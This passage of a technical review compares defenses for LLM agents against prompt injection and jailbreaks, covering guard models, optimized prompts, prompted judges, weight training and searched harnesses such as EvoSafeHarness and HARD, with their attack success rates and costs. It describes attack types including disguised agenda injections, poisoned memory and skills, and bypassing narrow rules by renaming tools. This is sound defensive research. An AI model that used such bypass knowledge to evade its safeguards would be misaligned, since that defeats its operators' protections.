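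An operator can also search over settings instead of wording. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, switched four safety paragraphs on or off in the system prompt of Mistral-7B-Instruct and combined them with three settings of an output filter. This gave 48 configurations. Optuna, a general program for tuning settings, searched them to minimize

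0.4 × malware ASR + 0.4 × jailbreak ASR + 0.1 × harmful replies to harmless prompts + 0.1 × latency,

after putting all four on a common scale.

Testing every configuration on 50 prompts of each kind took 7,200 evaluations. Optuna tried 24 configurations on ten prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on all 150 prompts, which took 1,470 evaluations in total. That is about a fifth as many, although the paper describes the saving as roughly tenfold. Optuna found settings about as good as the best from the full comparison. The filter added about 0.1 seconds to replies that took 7 to 9 seconds.

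The security results are weak. Measured jailbreak ASR stayed at about 90% in most configurations with the filter on. With 50 prompts, the margin of error on a malware ASR of 44% is about 14 points, larger than most of the differences between configurations. The same classifier served as both filter and judge. The "mild" filter replaced every reply that scored at least 0.5 with a refusal, so if the judge used the same cutoff, the remaining "successful" attacks must have been refusals that the classifier mislabeled. The "strict" filter required a score of 0.8, so it blocked less. The experiment shows that a program can search such settings cheaply, but the operator needs a sound score and a larger test set.

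### Building a guard or training the agent

Labeled data is often the main cost of building a guard model. Dingeto and Leeney used 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless examples from automated benchmark runs. Checking each one by hand for 30 seconds would take 31 hours and cost about $930 at $30 an hour. A prompted judge can need fewer labels. Even the certified search described earlier, with up to 79,000 judge calls, would cost only about $16 on Haiku 5.5 at 2,000 input tokens per call.

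Training resistance into an agent's weights takes more computing power. SecPO's full attack search on an 8-billion-parameter model used 288 chip-hours, and reusing the saved attacks to train a 27-billion-parameter model used 56. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, those runs would cost about $860 and $170.

The developer then has to check whether the training has damaged the agent, as SecAlign's training did. Running 500 ordinary tasks three times each, both before and after training, takes 3,000 runs. At the example's $0.29 per run, the retest would cost about $860, as much as the more expensive training run. It should also cover work unrelated to security, such as writing and arithmetic, because the training changes the model everywhere it is used.

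Fewer operators can now train a rented model because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users. Existing customers can keep using their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can compare an optimized prompt line by line with the previous version. This can expose a rule that bans all forwarding, a training example copied into the text, or an instruction that an attacker inserted through the search data. The review can't establish what the model will do, because the same wording can work on one model and fail on another, as the AEGIS detection prompt did. Some optimized text, such as RPO's string of tokens, isn't readable.

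A guard model scores every text, so a reviewer can run it on old traffic and count the errors at different thresholds, but the score doesn't show why a text received it. A generative guard's written explanation helps a person check the verdict, though it may not describe how the guard reached that verdict.

Controlled changes to the input can reveal some causes of false alarms. Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results and left only the values. PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught about the same share of attacks, so the formatting had caused many of the false alarms. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of each text, and its false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when the results were labeled as tool results instead of "other". A reviewer therefore needs to know exactly how the harness formats text for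 the guard, because a change in formatting can matter as much as retraining.

A detector's test score can be misleading if its training data includes examples from the same benchmark. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu searched PIGuard's training data and found 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though none of the attacks used in the test. Only two of the 15 detectors had enough published information for this kind of audit.

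A reviewer can judge a defense trained into a model's weights only by the training data and the model's behavior. Comparing the weights before and after training shows that billions of numbers changed, but not whether the agent will now ignore an instruction injected into an email. The reviewer can check whether the training examples included agent tasks and varied the position of the injection, but must run tests to see how the model behaves.

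### What to keep on file

Every review file should include the attacks and harmless tasks used for testing, the results, the exact versions of all models, and the name of whoever approved the defense. Its other contents depend on the kind of defense.

| Defense | What it is and where it came from | Evidence that it works | What a rollback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized agent prompt | Full text, starting prompt, search examples and scoring rule | ASR and utility on the agent's exact model | Earlier text and the model it passed on |
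| Prompted judge | Policy, permitted answers and settings | Error rates on the agent's own traffic, verdicts checked by people, and any certificate | Earlier policy and judge model |
| Guard model | Training data, labeling policy, input format and a checksum of the weights | Error rates at several thresholds, for each type and length of document | Earlier weights, threshold and input format |
| Weight-trained defense | Original model, training examples and settings, and where the harness puts outside text | ASR after one attempt and after many, and general ability before and after training | Earlier weights, or removal of the added ones |

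A text prompt is the easiest defense to roll back, but an old prompt may not work on a new model. If the operator rents the model, the vendor may also have retired the version on which the prompt passed its tests.

In Uber's system, Pal and colleagues log every decision with the agent's name, the policy version, the delay and the outcome. Developers edit a copy of a policy rather than the one in use, and test the copy on three sets of examples, which cover clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic. After a person approves the new version, it runs in "shadow mode", judging sampled traffic without blocking anything, and then blocks requests in a limited rollout. If results get worse, the operator restores the old version without redeploying the model.

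The log alone can't provide error rates. A sudden rise in blocked requests might mean more attacks or more false alarms, so people have to check a sample of requests, including some that the judge allowed.

### Answering a newly found attack

Suppose someone discovers that the calendar assistant obeys instructions disguised as a meeting agenda. The times in this table are estimates based on the work involved, not measurements.

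| Defense | Quickest response | Fuller repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized agent prompt | Add a rule by hand, in minutes | Search again with the new attack, in hours | The operator |
| Prompted judge | Edit the policy, in minutes | Search again and recertify, in hours or days | The operator |
| Guard model | Lower the threshold, in minutes | Collect examples, label them and retrain, in days | Whoever can train the guard |
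| Weight-trained defense | None in the weights themselves | Generate attacks, retrain and retest, in days or weeks | Whoever can train the model |

Testing should take longer than writing the new rule. Rerunning 200 saved cases would cost about $57 at the example's price. Without that rerun, the operator wouldn't know whether the rule had stopped the attack or broken something else.

Quick fixes can also make a guardrail block more harmless messages. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to a judge that already had a list of permitted ones, the share of attacks caught rose from 97.0% to 99.2%, but the share of harmless messages blocked more than doubled, from 3.6% to 8.2%. Revising the permitted list had worked better. One round of edits based on the judge's mistakes raised detection of out-of-scope messages from 83.3% to 93.5% without blocking more harmless ones. Those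 mistakes came from the same benchmark used to measure the gain, so the gain on new messages may be smaller.

Uber also considered a fine-tuned classifier for this job. It did well on the agents in its training data but worse on new agents and on agents whose permitted tasks had changed, so each change could have required retraining. With a prompted judge, the team could edit the policy instead.

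Lowering a guard's threshold is just as quick, but it affects every document the guard reads, not only meeting agendas. Retraining can target the new attack more precisely but may cause regressions elsewhere.

A business that rents its agent's model has to wait for the vendor to retrain it, and may then have to move to a new model version to get the repair. In the meantime, the business can add a rule to the agent's prompt or a judge's policy. One advantage of the vendor's repair is that every application that moves to the new version gets it, while a prompt edit protects only the applications that receive the new text.

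## Combining prompts, trained guards and enforcement code

An operator can combine several defenses. The calendar assistant could have an optimized system prompt, a guard that reads incoming email, and code that refuses to send appointments to an unknown address. Each layer adds overhead and may block harmless work, so it is worth adding only if it stops attacks that the other layers miss.

### When a second layer helps

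Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

When two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get through if the layers fail independently. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that the first one misses, 5% get through. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing.

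Adding a second layer can increase false alarms. If each layer alone blocks 2% of harmless emails, the two together block between 2% and 4%. In the worst case, both layers miss the same attacks but raise different false alarms, so the second layer doubles the false alarms without stopping any more attacks.

Separate error rates therefore don't show how well two layers work together. The operator has to run the second layer on the attacks the first one missed, which requires a large collection of attacks. Of 200 saved attacks, the first layer would miss only about 20. If the second layer missed two of those, its true miss rate on such attacks could be from about 1% to 32%.

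Layers are more likely to miss the same attacks if they check the same evidence. Two guards trained on similar emails may both pass an injection that reads like a routine office request. Code that compares a message's recipient with the worker's request doesn't depend on the email's wording, but it would pass an injection that makes the assistant enter the wrong meeting time.

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) measured how often attacks on one defended agent also work on others. It collected 82 injections that had each beaten one harness while still letting the agent finish the user's task, then tried them on four other harnesses. More than half (43) beat all four. If the four harnesses had failed independently and equally often, each would have needed a failure rate of about 85% to produce that result. The harnesses probably share some code, so layers from different developers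 might fail on fewer of the same attacks.

### Safety instructions or a check on every action

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) compared safety instructions in the system prompt with a guardrail that examines each tool call before it runs, testing each on the same six models. The guardrail raised the share of tasks done correctly by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points and beat the instructions on every model. The instructions added 5.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but changed the results by less than half a point for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro.

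The guardrail is a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge rather than a trained guard. It checks whether each proposed call has valid arguments, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is redundant. If a check fails, the agent receives written feedback and can retry up to twice. After that, the harness blocks the call and alerts a person.

With Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrail fixed 30 of the 151 tasks that had failed and broke two of the 429 that had succeeded. Most of this improvement has little to do with attackers. Only 182 of the 580 tasks contain a deliberate difficulty, and injection is one of five kinds; the others include error messages and missing data. Opus 4.5's most common failure was skipping a required tool call, and one of the three checks tests for this.

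The comparison also favors the guardrail because only the guardrail gives the agent feedback and extra attempts. Naik and colleagues based the instructions on an earlier benchmark and did not use an automated search to improve them. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the tasks and graded the results, so the guardrail may have steered agents toward answers that the grader rates highly. People agreed with the grader in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Naik and colleagues didn't test the instructions and the guardrail together, so the results don't show whether the two fix different failures.

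### Searched text and trained weights

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) tests a system that combines searched text with training. Its separate tests of each part come closer than most research to directly comparing the two methods. The text consists of a safety prompt and a bank of "skills", short written procedures that the harness retrieves when they fit the task. One skill tells the agent to treat outside content as evidence, not as authority to change the user's goal.

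The search changes either the prompt or the skill bank and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It keeps the new version only if the average reward rises without a loss of safety or utility. The developers then train the agent's weights with the improved text in place, first on successful runs and then by reinforcement learning. For a task with an injection, the reward is

0.25*U* + 0.5*S* + 0.25*US*,

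where *U* measures completion of the user's task and *S* measures resistance to the attack. An agent that ignores the injection but abandons the task earns 0.5, and one that does both parts correctly earns 1.

The table shows results for two 4-billion-parameter models. Utility is the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completes under attack. The harm score measures how far the agent carries out users' harmful requests in AgentHarm, another benchmark, so lower is better.

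| Change | Qwen3.5: ASR | Utility | Harm score | Qwen3: ASR | Utility | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 60.0% | 56.5 | 13.4% | 35.9% | 35.0 |
| Searched prompt | 1.3% | 58.2% | 43.5 | 5.8% | 42.1% | 25.4 |
| Searched skills | 0.9% | 60.7% | 16.8 | 2.0% | 45.8% | 15.2 |
| Searched prompt and skills | 1.0% | 59.9% | 15.8 | 3.4% | 38.8% | 18.7 |
| Weights trained on successful runs | 1.5% | 59.8% | 51.6 | 7.1% | 41.8% | 18.3 |
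| Weights trained with DPO | 1.5% | 60.9% | 55.2 | 7.0% | 43.8% | 18.9 |
| Weights trained by reinforcement learning | 1.8% | 26.5% | 63.8 | 9.8% | 32.9% | 57.1 |
| Searched prompt, then training | 1.6% | 42.0% | 33.9 | 7.3% | 43.0% | 37.3 |
| Searched skills, then training | 0.8% | 56.8% | 12.3 | 2.4% | 52.1% | 15.5 |
| Skills and weights updated together | 2.4% | 44.0% | 27.0 | 2.8% | 45.5% | 41.0 |

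The searched prompt resisted injections slightly better than the weight-trained versions did, and the searched skills resisted them much better. The skills also provided most of the combined system's resistance to injection. Adding weight training to the skills changed the attack success rate by less than half a point on either model, though it raised Qwen3's utility by six points and lowered Qwen3.5's harm score.

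Combining methods sometimes made the results worse. On Qwen3, the prompt and skills together stopped fewer injections than the skills alone. Training with the searched prompt in place gave both models a higher attack success rate than using the prompt alone. Mao and colleagues got their main results by training with the skills fixed, and updating skills and weights in the same run did worse.

These results don't show that searched text is generally better than training. The reinforcement learning run without searched text damaged the agent, so it was a poor example of what training can do. The comparison also included Meta-SecAlign, with ASRs of 2.0% and 8.6%, but not SecPO, which is stronger against adaptive attacks. On Qwen3.5, few injections succeeded even without a defense, so there was little to improve.

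The skill bank's text is still necessary after the weights are trained. A related version of Qwen3.5 that learned from the same kind of experience, but ran without the text, had an ASR of 1.8% and a harm score of 43.6. An operator who trained an agent this way and then lost the skill bank could lose much of the agent's protection.

### Searching for policy text and blocking code

Prompts, skills and training all depend on the agent's model to behave as intended. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) searches for policy text together with program code that can block an action whatever the model decides. The code can edit the system prompt, change or refuse a tool call, alter a tool's result, and keep records between steps.

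1. A designer model reads a description of the agent's job and the results of earlier attempts, then writes the policy text and code.
2. A separate critic, which can't see the search tasks or earlier results, looks for easy ways around each rule, such as renaming a file. The designer must repair any rule that fails this review.
3. The program tests the candidate on 3, then 12, then 30 tasks, and can drop it early if it is clearly worse than no defense.
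4. An analyzer model sorts the failures by cause and records lessons for the next attempt.
5. When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the highest score, which is utility minus ASR.

Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each combination of five models and three jobs: managing files, handling investments and serving telecom customers. The table shows average results on tasks that the searches had not used. Direct attacks are harmful requests from the user, and indirect attacks are injections. The other three defenses also control tool calls, but each used the same design for every model and job. CaMeL tracks where data came from and limits what that data can influence, DRIFT checks each action against a plan, and Progent writes a list of permitted actions for each request.

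| Defense | Utility | Direct ASR | Indirect ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

Progent stopped about as many attacks as EvoSafeHarness but lowered utility by 26.7 points, compared with 3.3 for EvoSafeHarness. Each EvoSafeHarness search used examples from this benchmark, but Progent's policies did not.

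Each combination was tested on only 30 harmless tasks, 35 direct attacks and 35 indirect attacks, so a single task changes a result by about three percentage points. The overall reduction in ASR is still clear. Across all combinations, the searched harnesses stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded without a defense and let through 11 that had failed without one.

The averages include some weak results. When DeepSeek V4-Flash managed files, 74% of direct attacks still succeeded. Each combination also had only one main search, and results can depend on the designer model. In a separate experiment protecting Kimi-K2.5, four designer models produced harnesses with average ASRs from 5% to 18%, although utility stayed between 83% and 87%.

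### Which layers the search kept

Only two of the 15 harnesses had a model audit incoming text for injections, and both protected Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the five agents. The auditor was always an isolated copy of the agent's own model. Li and colleagues argue that a weaker model can't flag injections it doesn't recognize, so its auditor misses the same attacks as the agent.

That explanation is plausible, but two copies of a model don't always fail on the same inputs. As a judge in the PromptArmor tests, GPT-4.1 detected nearly all the injections that often succeeded against it as an agent. Token use may also have been a factor, because at least some of the searches broke ties in favor of the harness that used fewer tokens.

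All 15 harnesses check actions instead of relying only on the text. In one investment task, an injection in a tool description turned the user's order to buy shares into an order to sell. The harness never identified the injection, but it refused the sale because the user had asked to buy. Some checks cover several steps. One harness allows selling an asset or paying an outside account, but blocks doing both because together they could empty the user's account. This rule might also block someone who legitimately sells shares to pay a bill, a case the test tasks did not include.

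The search dropped a general safety prompt from the harness for Kimi-K2.5 in the telecom job. The harness already limited which accounts the agent could touch and how many changes it could make, and it removed private details from results. Adding the prompt lowered utility from 100% to 90% without reducing ASR, which stayed at 5%.

The evidence against that prompt is weak, because the figures come from the 30 tasks used in the search. If a third of those tasks were harmless, as in the full training set, the ten-point loss came from a single task. Nine of the 15 final harnesses kept some policy text, including all three for Sonnet 4.6.

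Checks on actions miss harm that lies in the content of a permitted action. Emails meant to scam a client succeeded in nine of 15 cases both with and without the harness, because the user had asked the agent to email that client. Another check on the recipient would not help, but a layer that checks the message's content might.

### Text and code tested separately

Ruan, Li and colleagues (August 2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, measured the separate effects of policy text and enforcement code found by search. In their system, HARD, a model reads each failure and sends it either to a model that revises the policy text or to one that writes rules blocking tool calls that match a pattern. They tested the text alone, the rules alone and both together on an agent running DeepSeek V4-Flash.

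The last row of the table is an estimate for the two layers combined. It assumes that they fail independently, so each lets through the same fraction of attacks whether or not the other is present. A poisoned skill is a malicious skill already installed in the agent.

| ASR | Direct | Indirect | Poisoned memory | Poisoned skill | Adaptive, single request | Adaptive, many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
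| No defense | 66.3% | 20.5% | 63.9% | 60.5% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| Code rules | 53.0% | 19.2% | 30.8% | 45.7% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| Policy text | 16.9% | 1.3% | 32.7% | 12.3% | 27.7% | 4.8% |
| Both | 12.1% | 1.3% | 13.9% | 7.4% | 26.5% | 12.1% |
| Both, if independent | 13.5% | 1.2% | 15.8% | 9.3% | 24.9% | 4.1% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for the combination against the four fixed attacks: 15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%.

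The policy text accounted for most of the reduction in ASR, except against poisoned memories. There, the text and the rules were about equally effective, and using both cut ASR by more than half compared with either alone. In the first five columns, the combination's ASR was about what it would be if the two layers failed independently. This estimate is rough because the combined version's text and rules came from a separate search rather than from the versions tested alone.

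Attacks spread over many turns succeeded in four of 83 tasks against the policy text alone, and in ten against the text combined with the code rules. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the rules handled many of the failures during the search, which left fewer examples for developing general principles in the text. When the attacker then changed the form of the commands, the rules no longer matched them, and only the weaker text remained to stop them. With so few successful attacks, the difference could also be due to chance.

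The searched text also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under indirect attack, from 24.2% with no defense to 6.7%. The model that runs the search also affects utility. When GPT-5.5 ran it instead in the poisoned-memory test, the combined defense lowered ASR from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of users' tasks completed fell from 57.8% to 7.2%.

### Rules that fit only the attacks in the search

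Code always enforces the rule it contains, but that rule may be too narrow. In the many-turn test, HARD's code-only version accumulated 97 rules. They reduced ASR from 36.6% to 23.2% on the attacks used in the search, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on new ones.

The critic in EvoSafeHarness is meant to catch such rules before they receive a high score. Li and colleagues repeated three searches for Kimi-K2.5 without the critic. The resulting harnesses matched or beat the originals on the search tasks, but scored an average of 19.5 points lower (utility minus ASR) on new tasks. In the telecom search, the better search score came from a privacy rule that applied only to tools with two particular names, so an equivalent tool with another name would bypass it.

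The size of this effect is uncertain because the search ran only once for each version on each job. In the investment job, the version without the critic scored 18.6 points lower, a difference of three harmless tasks and six attacks. Narrow rules don't explain this difference, since an audit found no rules tied to specific names in either version.

The file-management search shows why the timing of the review matters. The designer, working without the critic, noticed that one of its rules depended on file names and wrote two better versions. All three candidates scored the same, so the program chose the cheapest, which had the fragile rule.

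*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang et al., November 2026) instead adds new attacks to the search. Its program first searches for harnesses that stop a fixed set of injections. It then looks for new injections that beat the best harnesses without disrupting the user's task, and resumes the harness search with those injections as extra tests. The program revises a harness further only if that harness keeps at least 80% of the original agent's successes on each utility measure. This is a firmer safeguard than subtracting ASR from utility.

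With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the chosen harness cut successful attacks on AgentDyn from 282 to 17 out of 560 and slightly raised utility. When the search continued from the same point without new injections, the best harness at least as useful as the chosen one allowed 146 successful attacks. This comparison somewhat favors the search with new injections, because its winner set the utility standard. Under the looser 80% requirement, the search with new injections found four harnesses that allowed at most 32 successful attacks, and the search without new injections found one.

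A search that used the same number of injections generated by fixed rules, instead of adaptive ones, also lowered ASR to 3.0%, but its harness was less useful. The 3.0% appears to have been measured on cases that guided the search, so ASR on new tasks could be higher.

### Adaptive attacks and new models

Li and colleagues tested one finished harness, protecting GLM-5.2, against an attacking model that revised each injection after seeing the agent's actions and the judge's verdict. ASR was 10.7% with the original attacks, 14.3% after four attempts, 17.9% after eight and still 17.9% after 16. These percentages fit three, four and five successes in 28 tasks, although the paper doesn't give the number of tasks. If there were 28, the true rate after 16 attempts could be from about 6% to 37%.

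The attacker was DeepSeek V4-Flash, which is far from the strongest model available. The test also included no undefended agent for comparison, so it can't show how much of the resistance came from the harness. In Google DeepMind's tests, attack success rates kept rising well beyond 16 attempts.

HARD's adaptive tests have a similar weakness. On the undefended agent, the adaptive attacks succeeded 36.1% and 30.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the fixed direct attacks. Unless the adaptive tests used harder tasks, an attacker would have done better with the fixed attacks.

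Harnesses found by search have worked on new tasks. Li and colleagues tested harnesses optimized on AgentDojo, unchanged, on AgentDyn, which has different tools. Across three models, average ASR fell from 12.8% to zero, and utility was 75.0%, compared with 73.3% with no defense. CaMeL also had an ASR of zero on AgentDyn, but its agents completed none of the tasks. All of these attacks were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the defenses.

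The evidence on moving a defense to a new model is mixed. Wang and colleagues moved their GPT-4o-mini harness to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without another search. Successful attacks fell from 180 to 5 out of 560, and the agent completed slightly more tasks under attack. The skills that Mao and colleagues developed on a 4-billion-parameter model helped another model of that size but did little for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They made an 8-billion-parameter model safer but sometimes less useful.

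Li and colleagues conclude that no fixed harness suits every model and job, but their main comparison is with older defenses, not with a searched harness moved from one model to another. The Qwen result suggests that some searched harnesses don't need to be replaced at every model upgrade.
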